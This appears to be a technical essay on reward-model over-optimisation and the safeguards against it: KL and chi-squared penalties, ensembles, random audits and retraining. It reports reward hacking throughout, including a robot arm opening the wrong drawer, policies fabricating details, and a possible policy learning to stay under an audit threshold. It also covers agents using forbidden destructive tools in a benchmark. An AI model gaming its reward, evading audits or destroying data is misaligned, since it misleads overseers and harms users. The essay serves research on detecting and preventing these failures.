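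Training does not necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that under the usual KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, possibly along with true quality. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Under the cap, making exploits more extreme requires either making them rarer or making ordinary responses worse. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, letting ordinary responses get worse loses less reward than making exploits rarer.

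Whether this matters in practice depends on the tails of the reward distributions that real reward models produce. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate extremely highly, but a policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of 13 nats.

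This is reasonable evidence that these two reward models had light tails, and weaker evidence about their errors, which the researchers could not observe directly. There are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences of the length they searched, so they may have missed some extreme scores. Reward models for agents could also behave differently. For example, a stock-trading agent's natural reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed.

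Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Another theorem in the paper shows that if errors are light-tailed *and independent of true quality*, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fall is that the errors are not independent, and that whatever earns a response an undeserved score also tends to make it worse.

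The paper gives a small example in which optimisation fails because the reward model's error depends on true quality, even though no error is heavy-tailed. True quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses correctly, but for those with quality between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with variance 4. If a system keeps only responses that score above 1, their average quality is 0.74. Average quality drops to 0.57 at a threshold of 2 and 0.34 at a threshold of 3. Few responses have a true quality above 3, so most that pass that threshold are mediocre ones with a large error in their favour. The paper gives the eventual limit as zero, but average quality actually falls at first and then rises towards 1, because at extreme thresholds the responses that pass come from the top of the mediocre range.

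### How much information a safe reward would need

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. The simplest version of their model has an endless list of possible outcomes, each with a small probability of being safe and a small probability of being attainable. The agent knows which outcomes it can attain and picks the one with the highest proxy reward.

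For the agent's choice to be safe, the proxy has to be right about the best outcome *among those that turn out to be attainable*, and the designer does not know in advance which those are. It is like leaving instructions for a shopper who will find almost everything out of stock. One safe outcome is not enough, and the designer needs a list long enough to include one that the agent can reach. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that an outcome is attainable, the list has to contain about $1/p_{\text{att}}$ entries. The paper proves that the information the proxy carries about the true reward must be at least

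$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(p_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Here $v$ is the probability of safety the designer requires, $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance that a random outcome is safe, and Bern is a yes-or-no variable with the given probability of yes. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer requires a 50% chance of safety, the divergence is about 4 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses gives at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in the gold-model experiment would be too few by a factor of 40.

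An incompetent agent is harmless in this model. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. They contrast it with a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward, which would rearrange the world to suit that reward. They define a catastrophe as a result worse than a chosen safety threshold, which lies below what an uninformed policy achieves.

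The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a severe assumption. Under it, a designer who learns that one outcome is safe learns nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise beyond the responses that people compared. The researchers extend the proof to clusters of outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that just as many bits are needed if either all or none of the outcomes in each cluster are attainable. If each outcome were attainable independently of the others, a large cluster would nearly always contain an attainable one, and a few bits might be enough. The result is therefore a warning about extremely capable optimisers in worlds where safety generalises badly, and does not estimate the danger from a present-day training run.

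Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. Given any information about the true reward, however little, some proxy and level of optimisation will improve on the uninformed policy, provided some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. The law uses the usual KL-penalised objective, but it gives developers no way to find the right level. Aouad and colleagues used a similar selection model to derive their law on comparison data.

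### A bad response that spreads while the average improves

In practice, developers use limited optimisation and judge it by average quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example that lets us follow a single bad response as optimisation proceeds. In the example, a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
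|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the bad response has in abundance, so the bad response gets the highest proxy reward. A developer checking the reward model before training would have little reason to worry, because proxy reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the starting policy's responses. The bad response is too rare to lower that correlation much.

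The policy that best trades reward against KL has a known form. It multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ is the strength of the KL penalty, written as β in the earlier formula for penalised reward. Lowering it means optimising harder. At τ = 0.05, the weights are $0.49\,e^{12.4}$ for the good response, $0.49\,e^{9.6}$ for the mediocre one and $0.02\,e^{12.8}$ for the bad one. Rescaled to sum to 100%, they become 89.2%, 5.4% and 5.4%. Gans gives the average quality at the start, 0.743, and its limit as τ approaches zero, 0.4, and the values in between can be calculated from the same formula.

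| τ | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average true quality | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.824 | 0.594 |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.857 | 0.613 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.862 | 0.619 |
| 0.03 | 91.8% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.861 | 0.620 |
| 0.02 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.850 | 0.622 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.784 | 0.625 |
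| 0.00625 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.650 | 0.630 |

Average quality peaks near τ = 0.035. By then the probability of the bad response has more than tripled, from 2% to 6.6%. It grows from the start, even while the average is improving fastest, because probability moves from the mediocre response to both the good and the bad ones. The average starts to fall only when the mediocre response has little probability left to lose and the bad response begins to displace the good one.

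Stopping training when average quality peaks therefore limits how far the average falls, but does not prevent the bad response from spreading. Even a developer who measured average quality perfectly and stopped at the peak would release a policy that gives the bad response more than three times as often as the original did.

The pattern also holds when the failure is more severe than a true quality of 0.4 and rarer than 2%. If the bad response starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and a true quality of −20, and the other two responses split the remaining probability evenly, average quality rises from 0.748 to a peak of 0.890 near τ = 0.026. At that peak, the bad response appears 4.3 times in 10,000. The additional failures lower the average by less than 0.007, while replacing mediocre responses with good ones raises it by about 0.15. The average is therefore highest under a policy that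 fails about four times as often, even though it fully includes the severity of each failure.

The bad response spreads here because the reward model ranks it highest, but it could also spread with a lower score. Under this formula, a response becomes more common as τ falls whenever its proxy reward is above the policy's current average. A bad response with a proxy reward of 0.50 would decline from the start. With 0.58, it would spread until the average proxy reward passed 0.58, and then decline. Only a response that scores at least as high as all the others is certain not to become less common as τ falls.

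The example also assumes that training reaches the ideal trade-off exactly. Actual training learns from the responses it samples, so it might not encounter a one-in-10,000 response for a long time, which would delay direct reinforcement of the failure. But neural networks generalise, so training on common responses that share the spurious feature could make the rare one more likely even if it is never sampled.

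### The same pattern in a robot

A robot experiment in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of the idea beyond the three-line table. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability that the robot succeeded from eight frames of an attempt. The researchers tracked one failure, in which the robot leaves the middle drawer shut and pulls the upper one further open. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so they could count these failures without relying on Robometer.

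For comparison, they trained other copies of the same starting policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They repeated the training several times with each reward and tested every resulting policy on the same 512 simulated attempts. They then ran some of the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
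|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by about 11. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well. Training on the simulator's record raised success at least as much but left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged, so the extra failures were not a by-product of the robot becoming more active. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

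Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, ranking a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But in at least three quarters of the failures, the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to mark down. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Because both scored far above the overall average, training made both more common and reduced the share of attempts that achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures could spread this way even though they scored slightly lower than successes. In a related experiment with a second starting policy, the researchers matched attempts before and after training and found that 302 attempts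 that had achieved little became successes, while 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. Before scoring each attempt, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position and re-rendered the images. Robometer could no longer reward moving the wrong drawer, and the extra failures disappeared.

Stopping earlier would have reduced the problem but not prevented it, because wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint the researchers measured. In a more restricted set-up, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, one optimisation method pushed hard enough to reach the later stage of the three-response example. Wrong-drawer failures took over and the success rate fell. The hidden growth of a single failure is then an earlier stage of the same process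 that produces the familiar decline in quality.

Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. The researchers compared the scores of those two outcomes and predicted that training would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The rule was right for all nine sets of training runs on the two tasks, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. They credit Shapira and colleagues with finding the same condition for sycophancy in language models, where best-of-n selection moved behaviour in the predicted direction.

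These failures made up between 14% and 20% of attempts before training, which is common enough to measure in a few hundred trials. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in 512, and developers would then have no scores to average. To apply the same test, they would have to think of the failure beforehand, construct some examples of it, and see how the reward model scores them.

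## Deciding how hard to optimise and which safeguard to use

Before a team optimises against a reward model, it has to decide how far the policy may move from its starting point. The curves in the earlier sections identify the best distance only in hindsight, and only with gold scores. Aouad and colleagues try to predict it from the number of comparisons collected to train the reward model, which every team knows.

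### A budget set by the comparison data

They prove that the policy's gain in average quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across responses, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This fraction is a rough proxy for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The possible gain grows with the square root of K until K reaches about log(2pM). Beyond that, a larger KL budget doesn't increase the possible gain, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are good.

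The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The bound from the KL budget uses a general inequality, which says that the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. In the model, quality is normally distributed and the starting policy picks responses independently of their quality. Setting $f$ to $t$ times a response's quality above the mean therefore gives a gain of at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

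A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses. It provides no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others brings no expected gain. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would gain no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, because the highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. This limit holds for any method of training the reward model.

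When data is the limit, collecting more comparisons increases the gain only slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M (ignoring p), or raising M to the fourth power. A team with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double its gain. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would increase the gain by about 12%.

To test the law, the researchers labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they found the number of draws, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold reward on new prompts, and plotted this peak against M. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were consistent, and 95 to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy with consistent labels, a straight line in M explained only 57%.

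These results support steeply diminishing returns but are weaker evidence for the exact shape. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%, well short of a doubling. The fitted curves also have a free intercept that the theory lacks. The fourth-power rule therefore comes from the theory, and I would not plan for a trillion comparisons based on it. The researchers also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

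The law is hard to use as an absolute limit because nobody can measure p directly. With 100,000 comparisons, the budget would be about 7.6 nats (best-of-5,400) if p = 1%, but 5.3 nats (best-of-540) if p = 0.1%. The law is more useful for estimating how the budget grows with more data, since ten times as many comparisons should support about 2.3 more nats whatever p is. A team that has already located its peak with a held-out judge could use this to guess where the peak will be after it collects more comparisons.

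More data also makes the proxy reward more reliable. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. At best-of-64, that share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

All of this concerns average quality. The proof assumes a normal distribution, in which a response 20 standard deviations worse than the rest practically never occurs, so the law can't help a team that is worried about such a response.

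### When to stop

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimisation during training. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, and found that the penalty worked like early stopping. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence whatever the penalty, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle at a lower divergence. The penalty raised the *proxy* reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened.

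They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much each update can change the policy, which slows its drift even without a KL penalty. They do not know why this indirect limit seems to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later trained a language model in a similar gold-model set-up. With the best KL penalty they tried, it reached a median gold score of 16.81, against 16.37 for the starting policy. Without a penalty, the score fell to 9.16. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because it doesn't show that a penalised run earns more gold reward than an unpenalised one *at the same divergence*. The scores compare policies at the end of training, and the unpenalised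 run may have passed through a good policy earlier.

The penalty can also stop a policy too soon. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent any decline, but that penalty noticeably lowered the final gold reward. A penalty is convenient because it restrains a run that nobody is watching, but a team still needs an independent measure of quality to choose the penalty's strength.

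With a moderate penalty, average quality may level off rather than fall. In one run that Wang, Du and colleagues describe, gold reward peaked at step 370 and stayed flat until step 600. The share of the proxy gain with no matching gold gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. When they weakened the penalty fivefold in an exploratory run, gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak.

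A plateau can hide failures on rare kinds of prompts. The researchers asked their trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Training against a reward model that favoured confident specifics raised the rate at which two policies invented details from 83% to 97% and from 95% to 100%. Policies trained against a second reward model, which favoured displays of diligence, fabricated much less but stopped answering ordinary factual questions. One of them went from 35% correct answers to 2%, while its average gold reward rose. Prompts of these kinds seldom appeared in the training data, so the changes barely affected the average.

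The researchers saved only the final checkpoint of each run, so it is unclear whether stopping at the start of the plateau would have helped.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles of five, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these to two invented responses, one of which gets too high a score from a single model.

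| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The mean still prefers B, while the two cautious rules prefer A. The mean showed the same weakness in the experiment. With a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, best-of-n with the mean eventually over-optimised, but the cautious rules showed no decline up to 12,500 draws. The final results for all three rules were up to about 75% above the average for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

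The main drawback of an ensemble is that every member has to score every response. Four or five members gave most of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single network with three scoring heads used less compute than three separate models and reached a similar gold reward.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from five separately pretrained networks. The models had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet two from different pretraining runs chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. This disagreement helps an ensemble. When summarising Reddit posts, outputs optimised against an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble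 that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But the members also shared biases. When the researchers trained a chat assistant against the ensemble, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, though only about 8% of the human-preferred answers had that format. Summaries doubled in length, but when the training rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members scored these outputs highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. According to the researchers, an ensemble expresses uncertainty about close calls near its training data, but far from that data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result, that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

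An ensemble can do worse than a single model. When Wang, Du and colleagues used the lower of the scores from two reward models of different families, judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 61.4% of the time, down from 66.6% with one reward model. Responses grew to an average of 728 tokens. Perhaps long, cautious answers were the easiest way to get a high score from both models, though the study does not establish this.

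I would therefore use an ensemble to reduce the effect of individual reward models' errors, but I wouldn't count on it to prevent a failure that a whole class of reward models misses. None of these studies measured a rare severe failure. In the robot experiment described earlier, two separately developed reward models both encouraged the robot to open the wrong drawer, so taking the lower of their scores might not have helped.

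### Limiting how much more common a response can become

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as common as it was, because each draw has only the original chance of producing it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why a large n is dangerous even when the reward model is accurate on average. More draws bring in rarer responses, on which the reward model may be badly wrong. They bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n as good responses become easier to find, and the other grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where ε is the reward model's typical error. They prove that in some cases the shortfall does grow as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

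Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws a batch of responses to set a cut-off score, then accepts each fresh response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. For the four scores used earlier to illustrate best-of-n (0.3, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.9), a caution setting of β = 0.2 gives a cut-off of 0.65. If the pool held only these four responses, the method would return the one scoring 1.2 about 69% of the time and the one scoring 0.9 the rest of the time, whereas best-of-4 would always return the one scoring 1.2.

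β alone sets how hard this pessimistic method optimises the reward, so drawing more responses does not make it optimise harder. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off. The right β depends on the reward model's error, which a team may not know, so β still needs tuning.

The rule comes from replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence:

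$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

Chi-squared divergence penalises increases in originally very rare responses much more heavily than KL does. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.08 nats of KL, but 50 units of chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, where a policy gained one unit of average reward at a KL of 0.01 nats, the chi-squared divergence would be about 500.

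Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum improvement. If proxy reward and true quality have a correlation of $r$ under the starting policy, then the gain in true quality, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where the proxy gain is also in standard deviations and $\chi^2$ is the divergence without the factor of one half. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, true quality must improve by at least 0.5. With a $\chi^2$ of 4 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A team can estimate everything in the bracket except $r$ without access to true quality.

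In their language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over KL, with a gold score of 16.94 against 16.81, and the KL result varied by 0.27 between training runs. The gains were larger in simulations where one action affects the next. For example, a policy controlling a diabetic patient's insulin could give only slightly less than the original policy at each decision and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reaches, as well as in its actions, worked much better there. This requires training an extra network to estimate the divergence, but it seems more relevant for agents with tools.

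A median score can hide a failed training run. In the same results, a KL penalty on situations in a traffic simulation achieved a median score of −1.34 over five runs, better than the starting policy's −2.28. But the standard deviation was 22.6. This suggests that four policies were good and one failed about as badly as training with no penalty, which scored −57.

Chi-squared divergence has a theoretical advantage over KL divergence for limiting rare failures. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the policy under a chi-squared penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier can grow exponentially with reward. In the earlier three-response example, switching from KL to chi-squared raises the best average quality from 0.862 to 0.878 and lowers the bad response's frequency from 6.6% to 4.5%, which is still more than twice its frequency before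 optimisation. The experiments reported average accuracy and average reward, but not the number of rare severe failures.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

The safeguards so far leave the reward model unchanged while the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons addresses this cause more directly. Wolf and colleagues found that the gains from retraining levelled off after about three rounds. They also compared ways of starting each round, and restarting from the original policy was the most robust. Continuing from the latest policy allows more optimisation but carries forward that policy's faults.

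Each round needs new labels, which is expensive if people provide them. The new labels are also likely to include few examples of a rare failure. If annotators compare 10,000 pairs, they will see a one-in-10,000 failure about twice, and two comparisons may have little influence on the reward model. Wolf and colleagues measured average gold reward, so their results don't show whether new labels reduce rare failures.

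*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model continuously without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. After each policy update, R2M pairs the responses it scored highest and lowest for each prompt as winner and loser, and trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

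R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 30.2% to 38.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, raised the win rate to only 31.8%, so the hidden states seem to matter. R2M required little extra computation.

R2M learns from its own rankings, so if it wrongly gives a harmful response the top score, the next update treats that response as the winner. The improvement in held-out accuracy suggests that this did not happen often on ordinary prompts, but the evaluation covers benchmark averages, which would not reveal such errors on unusual prompts.

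### Random checks during training

A team with a trusted but expensive judge can use it to check a small share of the training responses. Wang, Du and colleagues call these checks audits and borrow their design from the economics of tax evasion. Each response gets its proxy reward unless it is audited. An audited response gets the judge's gold reward instead, minus a fine if its proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance.

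The experiment tested whether frequent small fines work better than rare large ones, while keeping the product of audit probability and fine size constant. The policy had 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of comparisons in which two AI judges preferred the final policy to the starting one.

| Training condition | Responses audited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% |
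| Rare audits, large fines | 2% | 67.2% |
| Moderate audits and fines | 5% | 70.9% |
| Frequent audits, small fines | 20% | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 73.1% |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 75.7% |
| Penalty on length, no audits | 0% | 60.4% |

Frequent audits worked better than rare ones, probably in part because rare, very large fines made the training signal erratic. An audit rate of 5% was enough to get most of the benefit. The length penalty, a common and easy fix, produced a worse policy than using no safeguard.

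The targeted audits checked responses that the main reward model scored much higher than a second one did. They achieved the best win rate of the partial audits, but per audit they were no more effective than random ones. The researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of responses, but the rate drifted up to 8.2% as the policy changed. There was also a slight surplus of responses just below the threshold, about 3.6 percentage points larger than under random audits, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. This could mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits by staying under the threshold, which isn't possible when audits are random.

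Audits would often miss a rare failure. Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so a one-in-10,000 failure would occur about 31 times. Auditing 5% would catch one or two of these, and auditing 2% would probably catch none. A single audited disaster could still bring a large fine if the gold model scored it as one. The researchers did not test the audited policies for fabrication, so the effect of audits on even that more common failure is unknown.

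### Choosing a combination

For average quality, I would start with a larger set of comparisons and use a held-out judge to decide when to stop, then have the trusted judge audit a random sample of around 5% of responses if the team can run it that often. An ensemble is worth trying, but only alongside a check on features such as length and formatting that all its members might reward. A chi-squared penalty is the most promising way to limit the spread of rare responses, although the support for it is mathematical, not experimental. If the team can already describe a failure, adding prompts that provoke it and auditing every response to them would give far more evidence than random sampling.

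| Safeguard | Main cost | Effect on average quality | Evidence on rare severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Held-out scores to choose the strength or stopping point | Limits the decline; no higher peak in the original test | None; fabrication or evasion grew in penalised runs |
| Ensemble of reward models | Several scores for every response | Up to about 75% better in one study, worse than a single model in another | None; members can share the same blind spot |
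| Pessimistic selection | Extra draws and tuning | Levels off where best-of-n declines | No test; theory caps how much more common a response can become |
| Chi-squared or situation-based penalty | Tuning, plus an extra network for agents | Slightly better than KL for a language model, much better in some simulations | No test; one traffic run probably collapsed |
| Retraining on fresh labels | New comparisons every round | Gains level off after about three rounds | None; few rare failures would reach the labels |
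| R2M | Little extra computation, no new labels | Win rates 5 to 8 points higher than the same training without it | None; it learns from its own rankings |
| Random audits | About 15,000 gold scores per run at 5% | Win rate about 4 points higher | None; one or two audits per run for a one-in-10,000 failure |

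## What an average evaluation score leaves out

Suppose a developer has two versions of an agent that manages users' files and databases. Agent A averages 8.6 out of 10 on a test of ordinary sessions, and agent B averages 8.9. In use, A permanently destroys a user's data in 1 of every 50,000 sessions, and B does so in 1 of every 5,000. B could be A after more training, since optimisation can raise average quality while making a rare failure several times as common.

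| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Sessions in which the agent destroys data | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Change in average if those sessions score 0 | −0.0002 | −0.0018 |
| Data losses per day at a million sessions | 20 | 200 |

If each data loss is scored as 0, B loses 8.9 points in one session out of 5,000, which lowers its average by less than 0.002. B keeps almost all of its 0.3-point lead, although it destroys data ten times as often. In practice, a test of 1,000 sessions would probably include no data loss by either agent, so even that small deduction would be missing.

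Rarity is one of several reasons an average can hide a serious fault. Some of the others apply even to failures that happen in a tenth of all sessions.

### Dilution by volume

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that required outside tools such as databases and web services. Each model attempted each task three times, making 54,000 runs in total. Some tasks had "minefields", meaning effects that the agent must not cause, such as overwriting the wrong record. An agent that causes one fails the task, whatever else it achieves.

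Agents used a forbidden destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available (0.9%, or about 1 in 113). That is 44 times agent B's rate, but the comparison is loose because B's rate covers ordinary sessions, while some of these tasks deliberately placed destructive tools beside the ones the agent needed. The researchers present the result as good news because even the weakest models seldom took the destructive option. Whether the rate is reassuring depends on how often users would put an agent in that position and on what the tool destroys.

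The 75 destructive runs could hardly affect the benchmark's scores. The main score counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed. Even if every destructive run had made a model fail a task it would otherwise have solved, the average across models would be only 0.4 percentage points lower, while each model's own score is uncertain by two to four points.

Those scores mostly reflect how often each agent failed to gather all the information the task called for. This failure caused about half of the unmet requirements, and its rate had a correlation of −0.98 with the models' scores. Ranking agents by score is therefore close to ranking them by how often they leave work unfinished. That ranking is useful, but it is almost no help in predicting which agent is most likely to delete something.

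### Strengths that offset weaknesses

Two agents can also reach the same average by failing in different ways. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models use the information their tools return. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the model needed a tool, which returned a value chosen to contradict what the model might remember, such as an unexpected stock price, so the final answer showed whether the model had used the result. A rule-based classifier and two language-model judges labelled each response by majority vote.

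The best of 19 models handled 86% of these tasks correctly. Five models scored between 79.0% and 79.3%.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Did not call the tool | Ignored the result | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
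| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.6-27B got the same score, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored the tool's result in roughly 41 answers, compared with 5 for Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.4 Mini made up the difference by skipping the tool less often. This matters to anyone building a product because an ignored result is harder to detect than a skipped call. Software can easily check whether the model made the call, but when the model ignores the result, the record still shows a proper lookup, so a user has good reason to trust the wrong number.

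Larger differences appear when a team compares models on several safety benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) generated or collected results for 12 models on four of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads, and ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to break ethical or legal rules to meet a target.

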